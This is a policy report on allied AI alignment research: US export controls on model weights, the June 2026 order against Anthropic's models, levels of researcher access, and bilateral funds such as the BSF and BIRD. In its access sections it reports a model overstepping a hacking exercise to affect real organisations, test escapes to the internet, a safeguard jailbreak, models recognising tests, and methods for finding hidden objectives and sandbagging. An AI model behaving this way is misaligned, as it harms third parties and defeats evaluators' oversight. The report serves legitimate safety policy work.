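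American export controls still apply to an item after it leaves the country. If the company sends its weights to B, they stay subject to A's rules, and B has to check those rules before it passes the weights to C.

The Commerce rules do not cover most unclassified software and technology once someone has published it for anyone to get and pass on. They also do not cover fundamental research, as long as no sponsor can veto publication. The detector's training code could qualify as fundamental research while the team is writing it and as published software after its release.

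### British and Australian rules

Britain also requires a licence to send controlled technology abroad, including by email. It has no general rule on deemed exports and controls transfers within the country mainly when the technology may help someone build weapons of mass destruction abroad. Instead, it vets some foreign researchers in sensitive subjects before they apply for a visa.

British law exempts information in the public domain and "basic scientific research", which means work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and not for a specific practical purpose. The research exemption is narrower than the American one, which includes applied research.

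In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before sending the American journal *Science* a paper on a bird flu virus that could spread between ferrets. Dutch law exempted basic research, which it defined in the same way as British law does. A court held in 2013 that Fouchier's work did not qualify because it had a practical aim. An appeal court set the ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether the work was basic research. The detector also has a practical aim, but B's law would require a licence only if the code were on B's control list. Most AI research code is not on Britain's list.

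Australia moved closer to the American system in September 2024, when it began requiring a permit to supply controlled technology to some foreigners inside Australia. Citizens of about two dozen friendly countries are exempt. Australia also exempts fundamental research, much as the United States does.

### The AUKUS exemption

Since September 1, 2024, approved organisations in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States have been able to exchange most American military items and know-how with each other without a State Department licence. The exemption does not cover items on the Excluded Technologies List, which includes missile technology, nuclear weapons, naval nuclear propulsion, and the source code and manufacturing know-how for some especially sensitive systems. Canada is not part of AUKUS but has an older exemption.

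The Commerce Department made a similar change in April 2024, when it dropped most of its standing licence requirements for Australia and Britain.

The AUKUS exemption would help an alignment project that studied a model a defence ministry had adapted for a weapons system. It does little for projects on commercial models, because those models are not military items. The Commerce Department's change is more relevant to them, but it removed only the standing requirements. The department can still impose a new requirement on a single company by letter, as it did in June 2026.

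### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration put the unpublished weights of the most powerful AI models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, on the Commerce control list. The rule would have let companies based in 18 allied countries and territories, including Australia, Britain and Canada, receive these weights without a licence. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the rule for exempting published weights, which left most openly released models outside the controls.

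The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, just before companies had to comply. Lawyers describe its current status differently. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as rescinded, while *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes the weights entry as one that BIS does not currently enforce. Either way, American companies do not currently need a licence just because they are sending weights to an ally. But if the entry is still in the regulations, reviving it would be quicker for the department than writing a new rule.

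### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes it as the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, but with more safeguards. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export either model or transfer it to any foreign person anywhere, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States.

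Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell one company that it needs a licence. It takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation requires. BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds the letter cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither ground had previously supported a licence requirement for every foreign person.

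Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available. The European Union lost the access to Mythos that it had been offered only days earlier.

The British government spent the following days asking for an exemption. DW reported that Washington refused. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* traces the phrase "zero chance" to one unnamed source in the Telegraph, so that wording is less certain than the refusal itself. American officials also indicated that any relaxation would probably apply to all countries, which proved correct. Bloomberg Government's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026) reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong but that countries would be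 wrong not to diversify.

On June 26 Lutnick let selected "trusted partners" use Mythos 5, but not Fable 5, without a licence. The exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. All the partners were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A British engineer at a partner company could therefore use Mythos 5, but British government experts who defend hospitals against hackers could not.

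Lutnick withdrew all the controls on June 30, after 18 days. He said he based the decision on BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks the models now presented, according to the statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had agreed to find and address security risks in the models. It restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1 and began working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to partners abroad.

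### Is remote access an export?

Rozenshtein separates three things the government might want to control: the model's weights, dangerous answers it produces, and any use of it. The weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself. But when people use a model over a network, the weights stay on the company's servers, so a control on weights alone would mainly affect the company's foreign employees, including some who might fix a security problem.

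BIS had long treated the online use of software as a service, not an export, and set out this position in three advisory opinions, which Latham & Watkins summarise. In 2009 it decided that a company renting out computing power does not export the data that its customers create and send abroad. In 2011 it concluded by the same reasoning that the provider's foreign IT staff do not need deemed export licences to work on systems that hold customers' data. In 2014, in the opinion closest to the Anthropic case, BIS concluded that a company does not export software if customers use it in the cloud without downloading it. The opinions depend on their facts and do not mention AI models, but Mayer Brown notes that they were still on the BIS website after the June order.

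The wording of the deemed export rule also supports the critics. The rule applies only when someone releases technology or source code to a foreign person, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or the code.

The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone trains a new model on a very large number of another model's answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model, access to them begins to look like access to the technology. The Harvard essay compares the answers with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can sometimes work out the source code from object code, yet the rules expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison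 is good, though distilling a model may be easier and more valuable than reconstructing source code.

Rozenshtein suggests the government could also argue that an answer that helps someone use a controlled cyber weapon might itself be controlled technology. This would avoid the problem of release, because the user clearly receives the answer. But the letter controlled the models, not particular answers, and it did not name any controlled item that the answers would help someone develop.

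The Harvard essay also suggests that Anthropic could rely on the exclusion for published software, because so many people had used Fable. That argument seems weaker, because if users never received the software, as the critics argue, Anthropic had not published it either.

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require licences for remote access to controlled items, and the House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access*, 2026). Its supporters mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in data centres. BIS would still have to decide which items to cover before any restrictions applied. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, and the Senate does not appear to have voted on it by early December. If the Senate does not pass it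 before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued the government on June 23. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing that the order exceeded the department's legal powers. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which may have left the court with nothing to decide, and no ruling appears to have followed.

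The critics have the better reading of the present rules on remote access. The House would have had less reason to pass its bill if BIS already had power over remote access, although legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt. But no court has settled the question, and a company facing criminal penalties is likely to comply before it argues, as Anthropic did. An allied project should assume that the United States can do the same again.

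### The case for the order and against it

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. He described the result as the working equivalent of a cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

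Anthropic disputed this, saying the tester had found a narrow jailbreak that revealed a few minor software flaws, and that other public models could find them too. A person close to the company said the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it.

If Sacks was right, there was good reason to act within days, because hostile users could have exploited the models while officials consulted on a regulation. But the need for speed does not explain why the order covered close allies. Officials could argue that nationality and location are easy to fake online, so an exemption for Britain would also have let in anyone who could pose as British. That is a real problem for a model open to the public, but a much weaker reason not to exempt a few dozen named researchers at UK AISI.

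In a letter, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked for the evidence and for the standard that the department would apply to other models. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 act before treating the models as an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that "is informed" letters do not need interagency review (S&P Global, 2026). His statement answers that question for the military intelligence regulation but does not clearly answer it for the 2018 act.

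Kessler also said that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models and that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit their spread. Chatham House objects that restricting foreign access, including for other countries' safety institutes, weakens the shared evidence that governments would need in a crisis. This seems the most serious harm to alignment research. If a model's safeguards have failed, more independent experts should be studying it, but the order denied access to all of those abroad.

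Allies still do not know what terms they will get next time. The administration reportedly completed a framework for frontier models in August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear in October whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The United States also reportedly asked in September for UK AISI's access to new models to be delayed, which did not reassure allies.

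### Five acts in the example project

Suppose A has American law, B British law and C Australian law.

| Act | In ordinary times | Under an order like the one in June | What would solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher from C, working in A, prompts the model | Probably no licence | A needs to license it | An exemption that names the researcher's employer |
| The company sends its weights to B | An export, but probably no licence | A needs to license it | A licence that names B's site and everyone who may use the weights |
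| The team sends recordings of the model's activity to C | Unclear | Probably a licence | A written ruling from A before the project starts |
| The team publishes the detector's training code | No licence in A, and probably none in B or C | No change, unless the order names the code | Freedom from any veto over publication |
| The team emails the list of weaknesses from A to B and C | Usually no licence | Possibly a licence | The exclusion for reporting vulnerabilities, or a licence for named recipients |

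**Prompting the model.** The exemption of June 26 covered the foreign employees of listed organisations, so a foreign researcher at a listed American university would have qualified. C's researchers would not have, because they work for a university in C and no foreign organisation was listed. A should therefore add C's university to the list, or appoint its researchers to an institution in A, if the exemption allows this. Recording the activity inside the model requires much closer access than prompting it. If the researcher can copy the weights, the company may have made a deemed export even under the existing view of remote access.

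**Moving the weights.** Under the Commerce rules, sending or storing unclassified technology abroad is not an export if it has strong end-to-end encryption and no one has given a foreign person the means to read it. The company could therefore store encrypted weights at B's secure site and keep the key, but B's staff couldn't run the encrypted file in the ordinary way. Once the company decrypts the weights in B, it has probably exported them. Giving a copy to an Indian researcher on C's team may then require a separate authorisation, even if B has accepted the researcher's clearance.

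**Sharing recordings.** Recordings are harder to classify because they are neither the weights nor ordinary answers, though an engineer could use them to imitate part of the model. The exclusion for fundamental research is unlikely to help, since the company will not let the team publish the recordings. The team could avoid the question by fitting the detector in A and sending C only the result. But C's researchers could not then look for other patterns, so it is worth asking A for a ruling first.

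Publishing the detector solves the export problem more completely than any licence, because publication covers readers in every country and nobody has to check their nationality. It is also irreversible. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them. That is a good reason to keep the company's model out of the published code, but not to withhold the method. If C's researchers develop the detector on models with published weights, they need no licence for most of their work.

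American and British rules control some software for breaking into computers and the technology behind it, but they exclude technology shared to report or repair a vulnerability. Most jailbreak prompts probably fall outside these controls anyway. The exclusion applies most clearly when the team emails a weakness to the company, which can repair the model, and less clearly when the recipient is B's intelligence service, which might want to use the weakness. Sharing examples of harmful answers can also be a problem, because a model's reply about a dangerous pathogen may contain controlled knowledge. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) argues that rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk. The team should send a description of the weakness first, and the full answers only to people who need them.

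A should cover all of this in one licence before the project starts. American officials have up to 90 days to decide an export licence application or refer it to the president, so separate applications for each researcher and each transfer could delay the project far longer than the June order did. The licence should name the institutions and cover their staff of all nationalities except those A excludes in advance. It should also cover later versions of the model, because a licence for Mythos 5 alone would be little use once the company replaced that model.

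The Commerce Department can suspend or revoke even a good licence, so C's researchers should keep a version of the detector working on a model with published weights. They could continue working on that version during a cut-off, but could not test it on the company's model until access returned.

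## Access to models that companies own

An export licence lets the company share its model with B and C but does not require it to. Most joint science uses government-owned instruments to study things nobody owns, such as particles or stars, but alignment researchers study a commercial product. The company that owns the model can alter it, retire it or cut off outsiders' access, and the company's government can order it to cut off that access.

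The models also change quickly. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026 and Mythos 5.2 ten weeks later, on November 9. A team that spends six months building a detector has to expect the model to change at least once in that time.

### Four levels of access

"Access" can mean anything from using a chat window to having a copy of the weights. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that there is no shared understanding of how much access outside evaluators need. The EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate access" without defining it. It makes sense to define appropriate access according to the study the researchers want to do.

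| Level | What researchers can do | Studies that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Query access | Send prompts and read replies | Counting failures; testing whether a model deceives or sabotages |
| Safeguards removed | The same, with the filters off or a version trained not to refuse | Measuring dangerous abilities; finding out whether the model or the filter prevents harm |
| Internal activity | Record the numbers a model computes while it answers | Building detectors; finding motives that the replies don't show |
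| Weights | Run the model anywhere and retrain it | Planting hidden objectives; checking whether safety training lasts |

Query access is enough for a good deal of alignment research. UK AISI tested whether two Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, would sabotage safety research, and neither spontaneously tried to. But it could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognised they were being tested.

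Sending more prompts does not solve this problem. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share p of ordinary tasks, recognises a share r of tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one. The tester will measure a failure rate of

(1 − r) × p

If p is 1% and r is 90%, the measured rate is 0.1%. A larger sample only makes the wrong number more precise.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. A researcher who gets a harmless reply from Fable may not know whether it came from the model's training or the safeguards. Removing the safeguards shows what the model does on its own.

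In summer 2026, UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with the cyber safeguards off and the internet connected. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI might never have seen this behaviour with the safeguards on. But UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security team discovered the problem only when it noticed unusual data leaving the institute's systems. Anyone given this level of access also needs a well-isolated environment for testing, and UK AISI no longer connects such tests to the internet by default.

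A model's internal activity can reveal things that it never writes down. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading this activity reviewed transcripts of Anthropic's behavioural tests, and a judge scored each one. In 43% of the transcripts, the readings linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, an objection cheema (2026) raises in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

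A company can provide this level of access without handing over the weights by running the researchers' code on its own computers. This is also more practical than sending recordings of the model's internal activity, which can be very large. If a model has 100 layers that each produce 10,000 two-byte numbers per token (a word or part of a word), recording a 1,000-token reply takes 2 gigabytes, and recording 10,000 such replies takes 20 terabytes.

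Some studies require retraining the model. In 2025 Anthropic trained a hidden objective into a model and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send prompts, failed. Four teams are too few to prove much, but the result is unsurprising. UK AISI tested ten methods for catching models that deliberately underperform. Retraining a model on a single correct answer most reliably brought out the abilities it was hiding, though it sometimes improved honest models too.

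C's researchers need internal activity but not the weights, as long as the company plants the objective itself.

### Voluntary agreements with the institutes

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute, now US CAISI, access to their major new models before and after release. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI have since agreed to American reviews of their models before release.

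UK AISI has similar arrangements. It signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began working with Microsoft in May 2026 on dangerous capabilities and safeguards. It also works with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. Later that year they evaluated an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together before release.

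The companies get expert testing in return. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had given the institutes versions of its systems ranging from unprotected to fully protected. Testers could work out an attack on an unprotected version and then adapt it to get past the defences.

These agreements last only as long as the companies want them to. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that Britain would need new legislation to compel access. The EU already has such a law, under which its AI Office can demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them and appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluations. RUSI reports that companies are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator, so a legal power may bring less cooperation than a voluntary agreement.

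In the United States, the line between voluntary and compulsory access to models has become less clear. A June 2026 executive order invites companies to show the government their most capable models before anyone else sees them, and officials set the capability threshold in secret. Ten days later, the government issued the export order against Anthropic, which RUSI reads as a reminder that the government can compel companies to provide what they now offer voluntarily.

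### September and October 2026

When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1, it said that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access, including to international partners. The Financial Times reported that UK AISI had not tested the model before release, though comparable American organisations had. This was the first time a company had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The British government did not criticise Anthropic, and pointed out that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier.

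On September 22 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request covered the models launched that week, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

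No named American official appears to have confirmed the request. Politico quoted an unnamed senior official, and an unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on September 25. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment and the White House did not reply. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

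The Telegraph reported on October 11 that Washington had reversed its decision. The White House and the companies again did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). But the next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed on the record that UK AISI would keep testing models before release. Narayan had reportedly lobbied for the reversal, so he had an interest in presenting it as firm.

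The often-quoted figure of 17 days runs from Politico's report to the Telegraph's, but UK AISI had already missed Mythos 5.1 by the time of Politico's report. The reported reversal came 40 days after that model's release, and Mythos 5.2 replaced it 69 days after release.

British testers lost the chance to test the model before release and lost access to the version with fewer safeguards. But Anthropic made Fable 5.1, the same model with stronger safeguards, available for general use, so they could presumably still send it prompts like any other customer.

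Access seems to have resumed. Anthropic's safety report on Mythos 5.2 has a section on UK AISI's testing, according to the contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). No further American request to withhold models from the institute appears to have become public by early December.

### Should American agencies test first?

The anonymous official explained that the developers are American companies and that Washington wants to secure its own systems before partners receive the models. There is a good argument for this. A model that is very good at finding software flaws will find them in American government networks, and each additional organisation that holds it before officials repair those networks is another place it could leak from. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, as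 saying that AI companies could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. UK AISI's incident in July shows that even a capable institute can lose control of a test. If allies still receive the models before release, a short American head start does them little harm.

The allies can reply that the same model can find flaws in British hospitals, and that these need repair just as urgently. Britain did not get access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. Escapes are not unique to Britain either, since Anthropic has described four incidents in which its models reached the internet during tests that were meant to be closed. Without British testing, the United States also loses a second opinion from UK AISI, which Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, says has more overall capacity than US CAISI.

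The American case is strong enough to justify a fixed-length head start for models with serious hacking ability. For instance, US agencies could test alone for ten days, then UK AISI would automatically receive the model and have its own ten days before release. The case is much weaker for alignment research on a model that customers are already using. C's researchers would add little danger by looking for hidden objectives in it, at least if they worked on the company's computers.

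### Guarantees, contracts and a secure site

| Remedy | Main cost | What could still stop the work |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee between governments | Concessions to A and slow negotiations | A change of mind in A |
| Access clause in the company's contract | A higher price, and computing power for old versions | A lawful order from A |
| Secure site in A for visiting researchers | Building, guarding and staffing it | An order that covers foreigners inside A |
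| Open-weight models | The project's own computers, and weaker models to study | Very little, once the team has downloaded them |

A guarantee between governments is the only remedy that addresses the source of both cut-offs in 2026. But the British and American institutes agreed in 2024 to share access to models, and that agreement did not prevent the September request. A more useful guarantee would be specific, with A promising written notice before any restriction, a fixed limit on its head start, and permission for the project to finish experiments already under way.

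Allies would have to offer something in return for a promise of access, and Britain can offer testing. UK AISI has £66 million a year and has already worked with US CAISI to assess Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Even so, no court is likely to enforce such a promise against A. Stan reports that Narayan was "very confident" about future access but warned that anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

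The funders can also ask the company for a contract that specifies the model, the level of access and how long access lasts, and that provides for a replacement if the company retires the model early. A lawful government order would normally excuse the company from honoring the contract, but a request normally would not. A contract might therefore have helped with the request in September, though not with the order in June. The company's lawyers will probably ask for an exception for government requests, and the funders should resist it.

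Microsoft has gone further, promising its European customers that it will go to court if any government orders it to suspend cloud services in Europe. A research fund has far less bargaining power than those customers have together. RUSI argues that a shared standard on access would make it easier for companies to resist political pressure, because each company now negotiates alone. Allied funders could help by asking every company for the same clause.

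A secure site in A would let visiting researchers record the model's activity, or even retrain it, while the weights stay in the country. Companies sometimes let outsiders work on their premises, as Anthropic did with a team from METR. If each visitor needs an extra 100,000 a year, hosting ten for two years might cost 2 million of the project's 100 million. Secure computers and guards would probably cost more. B would also want a locked room for its prompts, like the British area at EPURE.

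The site's main weakness is that, unless a licence covered the visitors, an order like the one in June would stop their work as easily as if they had stayed in their own countries.

### Research on open-weight models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. American contractors wait more than seven months on average for a Top Secret clearance, which is longer than the gap reported for these two models.

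The gap may be different for alignment research, because skill at hacking does not measure how well a model can hide an objective. UK AISI has also found that giving AI agents more computing power changes their measured ability and how fast the frontier appears to move, so the gap may partly depend on how the models are tested.

Whether findings carry over to closed models depends on what the team wants to reuse. A detector fitted to one model will not normally work on another, as the linear probe example showed. Methods are more likely to carry over. For instance, strings that defeated the safeguards of open models have also worked on commercial chatbots. But a hidden objective in the company's model would probably come from the company's own training process, which researchers cannot reproduce on another model.

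Open models may also be worse at detecting when they are being tested, so a method that works on them could fail on the models that matter most.

Open models allow experiments that few companies would let outsiders run on their products. In October 2026 UK AISI published a study of open-weight protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The study found that the removal worked but that retraining the model might undo it, which researchers could not have established by sending prompts.

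C's researchers can check whether their method carries over by building it on open models from three developers, fixing every setting, and then trying it on a model from a fourth. If the detector catches 95% of planted objectives in the first three developers' models but only 60% in the fourth's, it has probably learned quirks of the first three, and there is little point in asking the company for access yet. If it still catches 90%, a trial on the company's model is worthwhile.

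A retired model from the same company would make a good intermediate step. It was trained in much the same way as the company's current models and earns little or no money. The company may still refuse to lend the weights, since they could reveal its methods, but it could let the team test the detector on the company's computers.

Research on the three open models that UK AISI assessed seems worth funding, although A may be reluctant to pay for it because the models are Chinese. The team can run them on computers with no internet connection. RUSI expects American restrictions to push more countries towards open models, so more governments will need to know whether those models have hidden objectives.

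With this approach, a two-year project might need the company's model for only two four-week periods, around months 8 and 20. A 40-day cut-off during either period would delay a trial but not the rest of the work.

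## Bilateral science funds

Researchers can study open-weight models without any company's permission, so for most of a joint project the governments only have to agree on who pays which researchers. Some governments have been making such agreements for half a century. A bilateral science fund is a body that two governments set up and finance together, with its own board and process for choosing projects. The United States and Israel have three: the Binational Science Foundation (BSF) for basic research, the BIRD Foundation for industrial research, and BARD for agriculture.

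A cooperation agreement commits governments to work together but gives them no budget. For example, the U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. Israel Energy Agreement Amendment Text* (2016) lets private bodies join the two countries' energy work "at their own expense". The UK–Canada partnership of October 2026 also has no research money. In parallel national programmes, each government funds research through its own competition without joint decisions, so two governments may pay for nearly the same study.

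Governments can use an existing fund to pay for research under an agreement. The United States and Israel did this with their *Agreement on Cooperation in Science and Technology for Homeland Security Matters*, under which the BIRD Foundation has approved 18 projects. In March 2022 the two countries' homeland security and cyber agencies announced that they would expand joint research through BIRD, and a year later they had selected the first projects, according to the foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The US–Israel Energy Center, which BIRD also manages, took much longer to start. Congress authorised it in 2014, and research began in August 2020. The center funds large consortia of companies and universities, which take longer to negotiate than a few cyber grants. Allied governments that want to start research quickly should probably begin with grants rather than large consortia.

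### Forms of joint funding

| Form | Who pays the researchers | Who chooses the projects |
|---|---|---|
| Common pot | A central office, from all the funders' money | A joint panel |
| Virtual pot | Each funder pays its own country's researchers | Usually a joint panel |
| Matched grant | A funder, on condition that a partner also pays | The funder |
| Lead-agency review | Each funder pays its own country's researchers | One country's agency, for both |

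A common pot pays for the best proposals "irrespective of nationality or place of residence", according to ERA-LEARN's *Distribution and monitoring of funds*, a European guide for research funders. Each government therefore has to accept that its money may go abroad. JPI Oceans' *Joint Calls* notes that funders tend to choose a virtual pot when the barriers to sending money abroad are high.

In a virtual pot, one country's money can run out while another's is still unspent. A good project with partners in both countries then fails because one partner can't be paid. ERA-LEARN's *Mixed funding mode* describes how European networks often cover the gap with extra EU money. PLATFORM (2015), a forum for managers of such networks, advises using some of the extra money as a common pot and sharing out the rest in proportion.

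Without lead-agency review, a joint proposal may have to win two competitions. If two agencies each accept 25% of proposals and judge independently, both agencies would fund only about 6% of joint proposals. Agencies often agree, so the real figure would be higher, but it can't exceed 25%.

### The Binational Science Foundation

The two governments signed the BSF's founding agreement in New York on September 27, 1972, according to the United Nations treaty series. They contributed equally to an endowment that reached $100 million in 1984 and has not grown since. The BSF pays for its main programme from the interest. In 2025 its grants budget was about $20 million, a fifth of the endowment and far more than ordinary interest would provide. The Israeli government holds the endowment and pays a high rate of interest under a formula the two governments agreed on. BSF slides from about 2005 describe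 the arrangement as an Israeli subsidy.

The contributions are therefore formally equal, but Israel pays more. Israeli scientists also receive more of the money, 65–70% according to Haring (2025), the BSF's deputy director. Between 1995 and 2005, the endowment's income fell by 28% after inflation. The BSF accepts applications in most fields only every second year.

Each government appoints five members of the BSF's board, and the chair alternates between the countries. The board sets policy and decides how many grants to make. Every proposal needs at least one scientist from each country, and the partners decide how to divide the grant. This gives both countries a share in every project without a national quota.

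In its latest completed round, the BSF received 317 proposals and removed 11. It sent the rest to outside reviewers, who wrote an average of 4.5 reviews per proposal. Of these reviewers, 17% were Israeli, 38% American and 44% from elsewhere. Panels of advisers from both countries then ranked the proposals. The board normally funds no more than 25%, so it turns down some work that the panels consider worth funding. Haring notes that this causes anger and sometimes accusations of bias.

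The BSF approved 35% of proposals in that round, a higher rate than two years earlier, mainly because it had fewer proposals to judge. It judged 306, down from 394 in the same fields, and made slightly more than 100 grants in both rounds.

The BSF had awarded more than 5,400 grants by 2022, according to Haring (2022). JNS's *US and Israel celebrate 50 years of scientific partnership* reports 179 grants from 605 proposals in 2021, a success rate of 30%. The 179 grants apparently include those from the joint programme with the US National Science Foundation (NSF), because the BSF's main programme made only 104 new grants that year.

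### Lead-agency review with the National Science Foundation

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the US-Israel Binational Science Foundation (BSF) began their joint programme in 2012. An American and an Israeli scientist write one proposal. The American submits it to the NSF, the Israeli sends a copy to the BSF, and the NSF judges it alongside its ordinary applications. Israelis sometimes take part as reviewers or panel members, but the BSF does not review the proposal again. If the NSF approves the proposal, the NSF pays the American partner and the BSF pays the Israeli partner with money from the Israeli government.

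The programme now covers more than 100 NSF competitions. Israel's higher education council set aside about $56 million for it over five years, according to JNS's *Council for Higher Education earmarks $56 million for joint US-Israel research program*. An Israeli partner on an experimental project can receive up to about $114,000 a year, whereas the two partners in a project under the BSF's main programme together get at most $75,000. Israel has similar arrangements with Swiss and German funders, and the Israel Academy of Sciences and Humanities' *Israel Science Foundation* lists Czech and Austrian arrangements that will start in 2027.

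Israel gives up control over which subjects it funds in return for a single review. NSF officials may reject a proposal that their panel rated highly if they think the NSF already spends enough in that field, and the Israeli partner then gets nothing.

Lead-agency review would suit alignment research because few agencies employ people who can judge it. UK AISI already leads the judging for the Alignment Project. But if A's agency led, it would decide which outside research into weaknesses in its own country's models got funded. B and C should choose a different lead, or keep some money for proposals that A turns down.

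### The BIRD Foundation

BIRD pays up to half the cost of projects in which an American and an Israeli company develop a product together, and the companies pay the rest. The two governments set it up in May 1977 with $30 million each, for research outside defence, and raised the endowment to $110 million in 1984, according to a history by the BIRD Foundation (2025). Ynet's *Israel-US BIRD Foundation approves $7.5M in grants for new joint tech projects* reports that in May 2026 it approved $7.5 million for seven projects with a combined budget of $20 million. The companies were therefore paying well over half.

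The companies repay the grant only if the project earns money. They normally pay 5% of gross sales, and the total they owe grows with time. The BIRD Foundation's *CPFA Topics* (2023), a guide to its grant contract, lists the total as 100% of the grant one year after the project ends, rising to a maximum of 150% after five years, with an adjustment for inflation. Before that adjustment, companies with a $1 million grant need $20 million in sales to repay it in full in the first year, or $30 million if they take five years or more. If they license the product instead, they pay 30% of the proceeds.

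Small companies can choose a different repayment schedule, set out in the BIRD Foundation's *BIRD Repayment Models* (2025). They pay 7% of the growth in their total revenue for at most five years. This is simpler for a company with one product, but the company could have to pay for growth unrelated to the grant.

BIRD takes no shares in the companies and no rights in their technology. The partners settle ownership in their own contract, which BIRD checks in draft but does not sign. They can also agree to split the repayments unevenly, for instance 70% and 30%, as the BIRD Foundation's *Guidelines Bi Lateral Collaboration Agreement* (2025) explains.

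By the end of 2025 BIRD had approved 1,086 projects in its main programme and paid out $412 million. Companies had repaid $119 million in royalties, or 29 cents for every dollar paid out. Interest on the endowment brought in $351 million over the same period, so royalties have provided only about a quarter of BIRD's income. The annual report does not give the number of applications, so BIRD's success rate cannot be compared with the BSF's.

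### Evidence that the funds work

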